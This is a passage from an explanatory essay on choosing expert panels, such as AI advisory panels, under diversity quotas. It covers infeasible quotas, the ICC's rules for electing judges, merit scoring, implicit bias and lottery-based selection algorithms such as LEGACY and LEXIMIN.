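| B1 | man | South | university | 75 |
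| B2 | man | South | university | 70 |
| C1 | man | North | industry | 85 |
| C2 | man | North | industry | 80 |
| D1 | woman | South | industry | 60 |
| D2 | woman | South | industry | 50 |

Suppose the panel has four seats and must include exactly two women, exactly two people from the South and exactly one from industry. The pool looks generous, with four women, four Southerners and four people from industry. Any two of the quotas are also compatible:

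- A1, A2, B1 and B2 include two women and two Southerners, but nobody from industry.
- A1, A2, B1 and C1 include two women and one person from industry, but only one Southerner.
- A1, B1, B2 and C1 include two Southerners and one person from industry, but only one woman.

No panel meets all three quotas. Everyone of type A, B or C has exactly one of the traits "woman", "South" and "industry", and everyone of type D has all three. Each candidate therefore has an odd number of these traits, so the total for any four candidates is even. The quotas require a total of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is odd.

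A solver would reach the same answer without using this argument. It typically starts by allowing fractions of people, because that version of the problem is easy. Here it finds a panel with 1.5 people of type A, 1.5 of type B, and 0.5 each of types C and D, which meets every quota exactly. The solver then tries whole numbers of type D. With no D's, the quotas require two A's, two B's and one C, which is five people for four seats. With one D, they require one A, one B and no C, which is only three people in total. With two D's, they would require minus one C. Every case fails, so no panel meets the quotas. With two attributes, the pipe network guarantees a whole-number solution whenever a fractional one exists, but this pool shows that the guarantee can fail with a third attribute.

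Relaxing the industry quota by one in each direction, to between zero and two members, makes it possible to meet all the quotas together. The two remaining exact quotas require as many C's as D's, so the number from industry is always even. With none from industry, the only panel is A1, A2, B1 and B2. With two, the panel has one person of each type, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such panels. That gives 17 feasible panels out of the 70 possible groups of four.

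With this pool, the number of panel members from industry must be even, so a rule of "at most one from industry" has the same effect as a ban, and "at least one" means at least two. A negotiator who agreed to either wording without checking the pool might not realize this.

### Repairing a set of rules that clash

When a solver finds that no panel can meet all the rules, the selectors first need to know which rules conflict. They can find out by leaving out one rule at a time and running the solver again. If the remaining rules still can't all be met, they discard that rule for the rest of the test. If a panel is possible, they put the rule back. The rules left at the end can't all be met together, but they could be if any one of them were removed. Among the eight candidates, all three quotas remain. Among two hundred limits at a real panel, perhaps four would remain, and the negotiators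 could set aside the other 196. The order of testing can affect which set of conflicting rules is left, so finding the smallest set takes more searching.

The selectors then have to decide which rule gives way. They can rank the rules and apply them from the top, keeping each one if a panel still exists and otherwise coming as close to it as possible. In the example, the ranking changes both the kind of panel and how much choice remains:

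| Lowest-ranked rule | What the panel gets instead | Feasible panels |
|---|---|---|
| One from industry | None or two from industry | 17 |
| Two from the South | One or three from the South | 8 |
| Two women | One or three women | 8 |

Selectors who would rather not rank the rules can look for the panel that misses the quotas by the smallest total number of seats. In the programme, each quota gets an extra variable for the number of seats by which the panel misses it, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. In the example, all 33 panels in the table miss the quotas by one seat in total, so this method doesn't choose between them.

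Even when the check gives an answer, that answer depends on how the selectors measure deviation from the quotas. Lang and Skowron give the example of a university department choosing a hiring committee of four from ten people. It wants half women, 30 per cent junior staff, 70 per cent from outside the department, and 55, 25 and 20 per cent from research areas A, B and C. No committee meets even the nearest whole numbers, which are two women, one junior member, one insider, and two people from area A with one each from B and C. Both specialists in area C are junior, so the other three members must be senior. The senior candidates are all men in area A and all women in area B, so the second woman must come from area C. The only woman there is an insider, so both members from area A must be outsiders, but only one senior candidate in that area is.

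If the department judges a committee by the sum of its gaps from the targets, the best committees have two women and someone from every research area, and miss the target for either seniority or outsiders by one seat. Lang and Skowron name a committee of three men and one woman as best by this measure, but their table of candidates allows these better ones. If the department counts only the largest gap, the same committees tie with one that has nobody from area C and two outsiders instead of three. Leaving out area C does not worsen that committee's score, because the gap is no larger than its gap for outsiders. A department that adopted this measure as a neutral technical default might lose a whole research area to a tie-break.

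Selectors can also keep the rules and reopen the call, but more applicants alone may not help. In the example, a thousand more applicants of types A to D would change nothing, because each would have one or three of the traits. A single recruit of any other type would be enough. A woman from a Southern university could join A1, B1 and C1. A man from a Northern university, who has none of the three traits, could join A1, B1 and D1, though selectors would be unlikely to guess that the pool was short of Northern male academics. A secretariat can test imaginary recruits in the solver and then advertise for the combinations of traits that would help.

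The weakness of all these repairs is that the selectors make them after seeing the names. If they decide in week ten that the gender quota ranks below the industry quota, they are also choosing between particular people, and rejected candidates will notice. It is safer to write the exceptions into the rules before the call opens. The EU partly did this by making its country floors depend on eligible applicants and on coverage of expertise. The International Criminal Court has much more detailed rules of this kind.

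### The International Criminal Court's self-adjusting floors

The Court, in The Hague, tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It has 18 judges who serve nine-year terms, and its member states elect six of them every three years. The balancing rules cover region, gender and legal background, with "list A" for experts in criminal law and "list B" for experts in international law. *Procedure for the nomination and election of judges*, from the Assembly of States Parties (the meeting of the member states), gives the details.

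The floors, which the Court calls minimum voting requirements, apply to ballot papers instead of results. A state may vote for up to six candidates, and its ballot counts only if it includes enough people of each kind. The procedure works as follows:

1. The Assembly's president calculates the floors from the judges who are staying on. The floor for list A is nine minus the number of remaining list A judges, and for list B it is five minus the number remaining. For each gender it is six minus the number remaining. For each region it is two minus the number remaining, or three minus that number if the region has more than sixteen member states.
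2. If a region or gender has fewer than twice as many candidates as its floor, the president extends nominations by two weeks, up to three times.
3. If a region is still short, its floor falls to half its number of candidates, rounded up. If it has only one candidate, the floor disappears. A similar scale applies to gender, so that ten candidates of one gender support a floor of six, six support a floor of four, and one supports none.
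4. After each ballot, the president recalculates the floors and drops any that voters can no longer meet. If voters could meet each floor separately but not all of them together, every regional and gender floor lapses.
5. Any regional and gender floors still in force lapse after four ballots. The floors for lists A and B stay until voters have met them.

The last step ranks the rules in advance, so that region and gender give way before Lists A and B. The Assembly cannot waive the lists because they come from the Court's founding treaty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*. The procedure also covers dual nationality, which the rules for both AI panels do not. A state that nominates a dual national must declare one nationality.

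The halving in step 3 mainly stops regions from filling seats themselves by putting forward too few candidates. If a region with a floor of one put forward only one person, every valid ballot would have to include that person, who would win automatically. Cutting the floor to half the number of candidates means that voters always have a choice.

According to the Assembly of States Parties' guide for voters, *Election of the judges of the International Criminal Court* (2023), each ballot in the 2023 election needed at least two candidates from Asia-Pacific, two from Eastern Europe, three men, one from list A and one from list B. Asia-Pacific had only three candidates, one fewer than double its minimum, but the minimum stayed at two because half of three rounds up to two. All three were men, so they also counted towards the minimum for men. A state could meet all five requirements with four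 well-chosen candidates and use its other two votes as it liked.

Asia-Pacific has had more trouble in other years. The Coalition for the ICC, a network of civil society groups, listed a floor of one for the region in its guide *ICC Judicial Elections 2020*. Then a candidate withdrew, and the Assembly of States Parties issued an adjusted table. With one candidate left, the floor fell to zero, and no Asian candidate won a seat, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

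Much the same thing happened in 2026, but the outcome was different. The Coalition for the ICC reports that the president extended nominations three times, the last two because of Asia-Pacific, and the region still had only one candidate, Yoshimitsu Yamauchi of Japan. The coalition's page lists a minimum of one for the region, but under the one-candidate rule there should have been no minimum. Anadolu Ajansı's *Uluslararası Ceza Mahkemesi'ne 6 yeni yargıç seçildi* reported on 1 December that Yamauchi won on the first ballot anyway, along with four others. The sixth seat went to Njoki Ndung'u, a Kenyan supreme court judge, on the fourth ballot. Njaaga's *Njoki Ndung'u elected ICC judge after four rounds of voting* reports that she won with 82 votes. The new bench will have eight judges from Europe, four from Africa, three from Asia-Pacific and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

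Two elections with a single Asia-Pacific candidate are too few to show how much protection a region loses when its floor is removed, but they suggest that extending nominations does little to help. In 2026, six extra weeks brought no second candidate from the region, which has dozens of countries. An open call like the UN's might do better because experts can put themselves forward, whereas only governments can nominate candidates for the Court. In a paper for the Assembly of States Parties, Belgium has proposed that the president also extend nominations when there are fewer than twice as many candidates as seats overall. The eleven candidates left in 2026 would have been one short of that threshold.

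Step 4 of the Court's procedure is a crude way to handle quotas that cannot all be met together. Among the eight invented candidates, relaxing one quota by a single seat is enough, but the Court would drop both the gender and region quotas. However, a president can apply the step within minutes during a meeting, without anyone bargaining over which group loses. A secretariat with several weeks and a solver does not need such a simple method and could drop only the lowest-ranked rule.

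The halving formula would transfer well to regional floors on an AI panel. If the UN set a floor of eight African members, the floor would stay at eight as long as at least fifteen eligible Africans applied, and would drop to seven with fourteen. The selectors would always have at least about two candidates for each protected seat. Under the EU's country floors, by contrast, a country's only eligible applicant is sure of a seat unless the appointment would harm the panel's coverage of expertise. The Commission has no compatriot to compare that person with, so it must rely on its eligibility test alone to keep out a weak candidate. In a panel of sixty, that is probably acceptable for the sake of including Malta or Luxembourg.

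## Choosing the highest-scoring panel within the quotas

Workable quotas usually leave selectors with many feasible panels. The obvious choice is the panel with the highest total merit score, and finding it only requires adding an objective to the integer linear programme. If s_i is candidate i's merit score, the solver finds the column x that maximises the sum of s_i × x_i while meeting every floor and cap. The result is only as good as the scores, and small decisions about how to produce them can change the panel as much as a quota does.

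### Producing the scores

Ianovski gives an example in which five voters, who could just as well be assessors, rank four candidates for two seats. Two voters rank the candidates a, c, b, d. The other three rank them d, c, b, a; d, b, c, a; and b, c, a, d. If a candidate's score is the number of first places, a and d have two each and take the seats. If a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, the totals are 9 for c, 8 for b, 7 for a and 6 for d, so b and c win and the panel has no member in common with the first.

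Marks on a numerical scale avoid that choice, but they depend on how strict each assessor is. Three organisations reviewed the UN's 2,600 applications, and probably no assessor read them all. An applicant marked by a strict assessor would lose to an equally good one marked by a generous assessor, unless the reviewers compared each mark with that assessor's own average. The UN has not said whether they made this adjustment.

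### Constrained approval voting

*Constrained Approval Voting* (Brams, 1990) describes an early attempt to combine scores with quotas. An unnamed professional association asked Brams to advise on electing its governing board, because some members thought that certain regions and specialties had too many seats. A nominating committee put up about twice as many candidates as there were seats, and members had to vote for exactly as many people as there were seats. The committee "engineered" the slate to keep the board balanced. For instance, the committee might nominate little-known people from a group that already had too many board members, so that they would lose.

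Brams proposed replacing this with approval ballots, on which members vote for everyone they find acceptable, and open limits on the result. He illustrated the limits with two regions, A and B, three specialties, X, Y and Z, and six seats. Each combination of region and specialty has a target equal to its share of the membership times six:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 3.60 |
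| Region B | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Total | 2.88 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 6.00 |

There are 65 ways to distribute the seats so that every region and specialty gets at least its target rounded down. If no region or specialty may exceed its target rounded up, 35 remain, and if the same limits also apply to each of the six combinations of region and specialty, only 10 remain. The winning board is the one with the most approvals among those that fit an allowed distribution. Under the strictest version, the most approved candidates in AX, AZ and BX are sure of seats, and the distribution of the other three seats depends on the votes.

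Brams thought the association could reasonably use either the 10 distributions or the 35. Using the 35 lets more popular candidates win but strays further from the targets. He also tried to narrow the 10 to one by adding principles, such as never giving a combination with a larger target fewer seats than one with a smaller target, but found that these principles sometimes rule out every distribution. Richard Potthoff wrote the method as an integer linear programme in the same journal that year.

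The association turned the proposal down. Most of the committee that considered it thought that sorting members into regional and specialty categories would violate the association's "unitary philosophy", and went back to arranging the slates of candidates. Brams also blames the lack of a crisis and his having worked closely with only about five of the committee's members. The other ten or so had his written reports and heard him argue the case at a two-hour session, but he suspects that they did not fully see the proposal's advantages. Engineering and mathematical societies with hundreds of thousands of members did adopt approval voting without quotas. The association wanted a balanced board but preferred to do the balancing out of public view. The UN's second assessment, with its unweighted criteria, is somewhat similar.

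Lang and Skowron object that the method needs a target for every combination of attribute values, and that the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of attributes. A panel of forty would average one seat for each of the forty combinations of gender, region and employer counted earlier. Their own approach sets a target only for each separate value, as the UN and EU quotas do.

### When selectors can go down the ranked list

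A secretariat without a solver would probably rank the candidates by score and go down the list, skipping anyone whose selection would break a cap or leave too few seats for the floors. With one attribute, this always finds the highest-scoring feasible panel. Suppose the pool is the eight invented candidates and the only quota is two panel members from the South. A1 and A2 take the first two seats. C1 and C2 rank next, but the two remaining seats must go to Southerners, so the selectors skip to B1 and B2. The panel's total score is 330, the highest possible under this quota.

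The method works because the limits form a *matroid*, a system in which a smaller allowed set can always be extended by some member of a larger one. If one allowed group has three people and another has four, some country must have more people in the larger group, so one of its nationals from that group can join the smaller one without breaking the country's cap. An early choice therefore never rules out a better panel later. By a theorem of Richard Rado and Jack Edmonds, going down the list gives the highest total for every possible set of scores exactly when the limits form a matroid.

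Nested quotas also form one. The Commission could therefore have applied all its nationality rules by going down a single ranked list, although its requirement to cover the areas of expertise would have complicated this.

The method can miss the best panel even when the quotas cover only two unrelated attributes. Suppose the panel of four must have exactly two people from the South and exactly two from industry. The selectors again start with A1 and A2, both Northern academics. The last two seats must then go to D1 and D2, the only Southerners from industry, for a total of 295. The best panel is A1, B1, C1 and D1, with 315. If the rules also require exactly two women, the selectors cannot fill the last two seats after choosing A1 and A2, because they need two Southern men from industry and the pool has none.

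Selectors do not have to accept the 295. When the quotas cover two attributes, such as the UN's nationality and affiliation, selectors can add each candidate's merit score to the pipe network from the previous section, and standard algorithms quickly find the flow with the highest total score. For three or more attributes, they need the solver.

With unrelated quotas, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. On a ranked list under a matroid, only the order counts, so it makes no difference whether A1 scored 95 or 91. With the region and industry quotas, selectors have to decide how much strength in one seat makes up for weakness in another. Ianovski describes two alternatives to adding up scores, which need only a ranking. One compares panels by their best member, then by their second best, and so on. The other compares them by their weakest member first. In the example, each method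 picks a different panel:

| How selectors compare panels | Panel | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | A1, B1, C1, D1 | 315 |
| Best member first | A1, A2, D1, D2 | 295 |
| Weakest member first | B1, B2, C1, C2 | 310 |

Comparing weakest members suits a panel in which one poor member can do real damage, and here it produces four men.

### What each quota costs

The *cost of a quota* is the total merit score that the best feasible panel loses when selectors add that quota. The solver can find it by running twice, once with the quota and once without. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* calls a similar quantity the "price of diversity". For the eight candidates, with every quota set at exactly two, the results are:

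| Quotas in force | Best panel | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| None, women, industry, or women and industry | A1, A2, C1, C2 | 350 |
| South, or South and women | A1, A2, B1, B2 | 330 |
| South and industry, or all three | A1, B1, C1, D1 | 315 |

The quota for women never lowers the highest score a panel can reach, whichever other quotas apply, because the two highest scorers are women and a good panel always has room for two. The South quota lowers that score by 20 points on its own. The industry quota has no effect on its own but lowers the score by a further 15 points once the South quota is in force. If the selectors had applied the industry quota first, they would have attributed none of the loss to it and all 35 points to the South quota. Neither order is more correct, so a secretariat that reports how much "the regional rule" lowers the score should say which other rules it assumed.

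Each additional reserved seat also lowers the panel's score by more than the last. Requiring at least one Southern member lowers it by 5 points, because B1 replaces C2. Requiring a second lowers it by another 15, a third by another 30, and a fourth by another 45.

The quotas disadvantage some candidates more than others. The South quota removes C1 and C2, the only industry members of the top four, although it is unrelated to industry. When the industry quota brings C1 back, A2 loses her seat despite having the second-highest score in the pool. *Fairly Allocating Utility in Constrained Multiwinner Elections* (2022) describes how panels chosen under minimum quotas can systematically favour lower-ranked candidates, and applies standards such as envy-freeness to share the loss more fairly.

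A pool of eight exaggerates how much quotas lower the panel's total score, since a real panel has far more applicants per seat. Suppose that 25 of the UN's 2,600 applicants were African, the same share as among the experts in the Delphi study described earlier, and that their scores were distributed like everyone else's. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, requiring at least eight Africans lowers the total by about 3 per cent. If a few applicants score far above the rest, so that doubling a score makes it four times as rare, the total falls by about 7 per cent. The loss is smaller with the even spread because many applicants score near the top.

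The UN could answer much of the complaint about transparency by publishing the total score of its forty members and that of the forty highest-scoring applicants. Neither total would identify a rejected applicant. The UN could do this only if its reviewers kept comparable scores.

### Quotas that selectors may miss

Once selectors know how many points each reserved seat takes off the panel's total, they can turn a hard quota into a soft one by setting a penalty for missing it. The solver subtracts, say, 10 points from a panel's total for every seat by which it falls short of a floor. With a floor of two Southern members in the example, a penalty below 5 leaves the top four in place, a penalty between 5 and 15 brings in one Southern member, and a penalty above 15 brings in both. This is easy to compute, but someone has to justify the size of the penalty, which amounts to saying how many points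 of expertise a Southern member is worth.

Lang and Skowron leave out merit and look for the panel whose composition is closest to a target. With a single attribute and enough candidates, their three measures of closeness all lead to Alexander Hamilton's method of sharing out seats. Each group gets the whole-number part of its share, and the remaining seats go to the groups with the largest remainders. If the UN had used this method to share its forty seats among the regional groups by number of states, Africa and Asia-Pacific would have received 11 each, Latin America and the Caribbean 7, Western Europe and Others 6 and Eastern Europe 5. Matching this allocation would mean replacing nine of the forty actual members with people from other regions.

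Selectors can consider both closeness to a target and merit by using scores to break ties between equally close panels. In the earlier example with eight candidates, the rules required exactly two women, two Southerners and one person from industry. No panel could meet them, but 33 panels missed by one seat. The highest-scoring of these is A1, A2, B1 and C1, which has 345 points and is one Southerner short.

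Aziz (2018), in *A Rule for Committee Selection with Soft Diversity Constraints*, proposes a method that needs only a ranking and a list of floors, and that always returns a panel. He wants the panel to have two properties:

- *Type optimality*: no exchange of one member for one outsider would bring the panel closer to its floors without harming any of them. An exchange harms a floor if the panel met it before and no longer does, or already missed it and now misses it by more.
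- *Justified envy-freeness*: no rejected candidate ranks above a member without a good reason. The reason must be that the member has an attribute value which the rejected candidate lacks, and that the panel has no more people with that value than the floor requires.

Selectors can achieve envy-freeness by taking the top of the list, or type optimality by ignoring merit, but Aziz's procedure achieves both. While a floor is unmet and seats remain, the selectors add the highest-ranked candidate who counts towards that floor. They fill any remaining seats from the top of the list. Then they make single exchanges that bring the panel closer to its floors until no such exchange is possible. Finally, they replace members with any outsiders who have justified envy.

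Aziz proves that this last step cannot undo type optimality. The number of steps in the whole procedure grows at most with the square of the number of candidates, so it is quick even for thousands. It avoids the hardness of the general problem by checking only one exchange at a time. Looking for improvements that exchange several people at once would be NP-complete.

The drawback is that the result can depend on the order in which selectors deal with the floors. For the clashing rules above, with each exact quota written as floors on both sides (at least two women and at least two men, for example), the procedure gives A1, A2, B1 and C1 if selectors start with gender. If they start with the South, it gives A1, A2, B1 and B2, which has nobody from industry and scores 330. Both panels have both properties. Selectors who use the rule should therefore publish the order in advance.

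Justified envy-freeness is useful even to selectors who prefer a solver, because it lets them give every rejected applicant a specific reason, such as "she ranked below you, but the panel had only two Southerners and needed two". Aziz points out that the highest-scoring panel under hard floors also has this property, so selectors can choose by total score without losing it.

### When a quota can raise merit

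Adding a quota can never raise the best total score, because it only removes panels from consideration. But selectors care about scores as a measure of expertise, and assessors' scores can be systematically biased. If they are, a quota that lowers the total score may raise the panel's actual expertise.

In the example, suppose that assessors undervalue everyone from the South, whose true merit is f times their score. A1, A2, B1 and B2 are then worth 185 + 145f, while A1, A2, C1 and C2 are still worth 350, so reserving two seats for the South is better than reserving none if f is above 165/145, or about 1.14. Reserving one seat, which gives A1, A2, B1 and C1, is better than reserving none if f is above 1.07, and reserving a second improves the panel further only if f is above 1.21. At f = 1.15, reserving two seats is better than reserving none but worse than reserving one.

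Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002 and which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coach's job. Their pool has n majority applicants and αn minority applicants. Everyone's true value comes from the same power law, with probability t^−(1+δ) of being at least t. When δ is small, a few people are far ahead of the rest. The committee sees majority applicants' values correctly, divides minority applicants' values by a bias factor β, and chooses the top k. The rule changes the choice only if all k come from the majority, in which case the committee must replace the lowest of them with its highest-ranked minority applicant.

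When bias is total and k is 2, a reserved place replaces the second-best majority applicant with the best minority applicant. If the best majority applicant has an expected value of z, the second best has an expected value of δ/(1+δ) × z, and the best minority applicant has one of α^(1/(1+δ)) × z. With δ = 1, these are z/2 and √α × z, so the reserved place raises the expected total whenever the minority is more than a quarter of the size of the majority.

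Real bias is less than total, and it must be fairly large before the reserved place helps on average. For each combination of α and δ, there is at most one threshold for β above which it does. With two places, equally large groups and δ = 1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.85, so the committee would have to rate minority applicants at little more than half their true value. Below that threshold, the majority runner-up who loses the place has a higher value on average than the minority applicant who gains it. If a reserved place helps when there are k places, it also helps when there are k + 1, provided that k is small compared with the pool.

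To make this argument, defenders of quotas have to establish two claims. The first is that the bias exists. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite research in which evaluators rated women and minority candidates lower than others with the same record. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, cite a Swedish study of fellowships in which women without ties to the evaluation committee got lower marks than women with such ties or men without them. Neither paper offers evidence about applicants from developing countries. Reviewers may plausibly undervalue CVs that list unfamiliar universities and journals, but a secretariat should test this, for example by having a second group mark a sample of files with names and institutions removed.

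The other claim is that the groups are equally good to begin with. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume this as the natural first case, and think real differences are small in many settings compared with the effect of bias. The assumption is less safe for AI, where researchers in poor countries have had less access to large computers and leading laboratories. If their lower scores partly reflect fewer chances to build expertise, a floor does lower the panel's merit as the assessors define it, and its defenders need a different reason, such as local knowledge or governments' acceptance of the panel.

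The case for floors is that nobody knows the size of the bias, so selectors can't simply correct the scores. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that, in large pools, floors can recover almost all the merit lost to bias without that knowledge. But when people can belong to two undervalued groups, the floors have to apply to each combination of groups.

In one model, the biases multiply. If gender bias reduces women's scores to 0.9 of their true value and regional bias reduces scores for people from the South to 0.8, a woman from the South is scored at 0.72 of her true value. Separate floors for women and for the South let selectors pick too many people from some combinations of gender and region and too few from others. In one extreme case, even the best separate floors yield at most eight-ninths of the available merit. Setting a floor for each combination, roughly proportional to its size, yields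 close to all of it.

This is a strong argument for counting combinations, as Brams did, but Lang and Skowron's objection still applies. A panel of forty cannot give proportional floors to forty combinations when most are entitled to less than one seat. The theorem also needs the number of seats to grow with the pool, whereas the UN filled 40 seats from 2,600 applications, or about 1.5 per cent. Mehrotra and colleagues note that when selectors choose so small a fraction and true merit is spread evenly across groups, even an extremely biased committee loses little merit, because every group has enough people near the top. A UN panel might reasonably add only one or two combined floors, such as one for African women.

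Floors may also change how assessors judge candidates. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) models committees that select repeatedly and learn from the people they chose. Terms last two years on the EU panel and three on the UN panel, so assessors could compare their scores with members' actual work before the next round.

Scores can also be noisy without being biased, and the remedy is then different. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) treats differences in noise between groups as a separate source of discrimination. Suppose two groups are equally good, with true merit varying by a standard deviation of 10 points, and assessors' errors have a standard deviation of 5 points for familiar applicants and 10 for unfamiliar ones. About 1.3 per cent of the familiar group will score at least 25 points above average, compared with 3.9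 per cent of the unfamiliar group. More of the unfamiliar group reach the top by luck, so a very selective panel will have too many of them. A floor for that group would do nothing, and one for the familiar group would raise true merit. Giving unfamiliar applicants' files to more assessors would be simpler.

### Whether members' merits add up

Adding scores assumes that a member's contribution doesn't depend on who else is on the panel. Hong and Page (2004) challenged this assumption in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, computer agents search 2,000 points in a circle for the one with the highest value. Each agent has three different step lengths between 1 and 20, in a fixed order, which makes 6,840 possible agents. An agent moves ahead whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value and stops when none does. A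 group of ten randomly chosen agents did better than a group of the ten agents with the best individual results.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Page later summarized as "diversity trumps ability". Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Its assumptions guarantee that no agent always finds the best solution alone, that all the agents together always do, and that several copies of one agent do no better than a single copy. The proof draws so many agents, with repeats, that the random group almost surely contains every kind, while the "best" group contains only copies of the top agent. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to human applicants, who can't be copied.

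Thompson, a mathematician, reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. She built groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment shows the benefit of randomness, which computer scientists had long known about. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to allow what it presents as a fair comparison, and derives a theorem that ability trumps diversity. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, finds that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

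Thompson's criticism of the theorem is convincing, and AI panels should not rely on the theorem. Even if it were sound, it concerns differences in how people search for an answer, and two people of different nationalities may have learned the same methods at the same university.

A simpler reason to doubt that a panel's merit is the sum of its members' merits is that their errors can cancel out if they differ, but not if they are shared. Suppose that 40 per cent of firms in some country use AI, and two panel members estimate 30 and 34 per cent. Their average, 32, is off by 8 points. If someone who estimates 52 replaces the better estimator, the average becomes 41, off by only 1, although the new member is the worst of the three. In general, the squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates.

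How far this applies depends on the panel's task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than ability when groups estimate a quantity, and that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. A panel on AI risk does both kinds of work, and it usually negotiates a text instead of averaging its members' estimates.

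Scores given to one person at a time cannot capture such effects. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, note the same limit in approval ballots, where voters cannot indicate that certain candidates would work particularly well together. Selectors can still include some of these effects in the programme by rewarding coverage. They add a yes-or-no variable for each field, which can be 1 only if some member knows that field, and give it a bonus in the total. In the example, with quotas for two women and two Southerners, a bonus of more than 15 points for having industry experience on the panel would make the solver choose A1, B1, C1 and D1 without any industry quota. The industry quota lowered the total score by the same 15 points, so selectors who impose it implicitly value industry experience at 15 points or more.

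## Drawing a panel by lot within the quotas

Selection by score returns the same panel every time if the scores and quotas don't change. A lottery can return many different panels, so its organisers have to decide how likely each one should be. Most methods for setting these probabilities come from citizens' assemblies and the computer scientists who write software for them. The software would work the same way on a pool of AI experts, though whether to choose experts by lot is a separate question.

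### From invitation to panel

Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, describe three steps that organisers of citizens' assemblies usually follow:

1. They invite a large random sample of residents.
2. The people who accept become the pool.
3. A *selection algorithm* draws the panel from the pool at random, within quotas that reflect the population. A panel of forty might need between 19 and 21 women, for example.

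Typically only 2 to 5 per cent of people invited to join a panel accept, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Those who accept tend to be older and better educated than the population, and a simple draw from this pool would give the panel the same skew. Quotas correct this, but they usually make it impossible to give everyone the same chance of ending up on the panel (their *selection probability*). If three-quarters of the pool are men and half the seats must go to women, women's average chance of selection must be three times men's.

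The algorithm in the 2020 paper is meant to even out the chances of selection across the whole population, including people who never received a letter. Suppose 2 per cent of renters accept an invitation and 4 per cent of homeowners do. The algorithm then gives a renter in the pool twice a homeowner's chance of selection, which cancels the difference. In general, each volunteer has a weight of 1 divided by their probability of accepting, and their selection probability is the panel size, k, times their share of the pool's total weight. Nobody can observe the probability of accepting, so the researchers estimated it by comparing the pool with a survey of the general population.

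This correction depends on knowing who could have received an invitation. With an open call like the UN's, nobody knows how many suitable experts saw it and decided not to apply. A lottery among the applicants could therefore make chances fair only within that pool, which is also the aim of most software for selecting citizens' assemblies.

### Stratified sampling

The simplest method is to divide the pool into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and fix the number of seats for each. A panel of 25 might have 6 seats for people aged 18 to 29, 8 for ages 30 to 44, 7 for ages 45 to 64, and 4 for ages 65 and over. The organisers draw names at random within each group, so each person's chance of selection is the group's number of seats divided by its number of members.

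Exact shares are rarely whole numbers. Equality by Lot's *Paper* (2019), a blog post about research on stratified sampling, gives the example of the Irish citizens' assembly, where women's proportional share of the 99 seats was about 50.66. Organisers can keep everyone's chance equal by reserving 51 seats for women 66 per cent of the time and 50 seats the rest of the time. With many groups, this rounding needs care because it can make some group's share of the panel much less predictable. The researchers also found that stratifying makes a panel's mix of opinions match the population's more closely, about as much as adding several seats would, even when the organisers don't know who holds which opinion.

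Stratified sampling works well for one attribute. To cover several, organisers need a separate group for every combination, and the combinations soon outnumber the seats. Assembly organisers therefore set quotas on each attribute separately. Each person then counts towards several quotas, so drawing names group by group no longer works.

### LEGACY: picking people one at a time

Organisers used to solve this by picking members one at a time. The best-documented version is LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, used for its assemblies. At each step, LEGACY uses a rough rule to identify people whose selection seems unlikely to break a quota later, then draws one of them at random. Such methods may need several attempts, but they usually find a panel, even though the general problem is hard.

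Picking panel members one at a time can distort people's chances, as the example of the eight invented candidates shows. As before, type A are Northern women and type B are Southern men, all from universities, while type C are Northern men and type D are Southern women, all from industry. Under the relaxed rules (two women, two Southerners and at most two people from industry), the 17 feasible panels are the all-academic panel of A1, A2, B1 and B2, and the 16 panels with one person of each type.

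The organisers could pick people at random and refuse only those who would take the panel over a limit of two women, two men, two Northerners, two Southerners or two people from industry. One time in fourteen, they would start with both C's or both D's, find that nobody left in the pool fits, and have to begin again. About 13 per cent of completed panels would be the all-academic one, although it is only one of the 17 feasible panels. Each academic would have a 56 per cent chance of a seat and each industry candidate a 44 per cent chance. The organisers would not have chosen these chances, and would know them only if they worked them out or ran the draw thousands of times.

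In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021), Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues ran LEGACY 10,000 times on each of ten real pools from six organisations. In nine of the pools, at least one person had almost no chance of being selected. For a panel of 110 from a pool of 1,727, the average chance was 6.4 per cent, but the least likely person had a chance of at most 0.03 per cent.

The people with the lowest chances usually had many traits that were over-represented in the pool. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues measured this by dividing each trait's share of the pool by its share of the panel's quotas, then multiplying the ratios for all of a person's traits. If graduates are twice as common in the pool as on the panel, and people over 65 are one and a half times as common, a graduate over 65 scores 3. Such people are also more likely to join a pool, but not by nearly enough to make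 up for their low chance of selection. In the typical pool, the least likely person had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To compensate, that person would have to accept invitations more than a hundred times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible when 2 to 5 per cent of people accept.

### LEXIMIN: raising the lowest chance

The same researchers proposed choosing the selection probabilities before drawing the panel. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest probability as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on.

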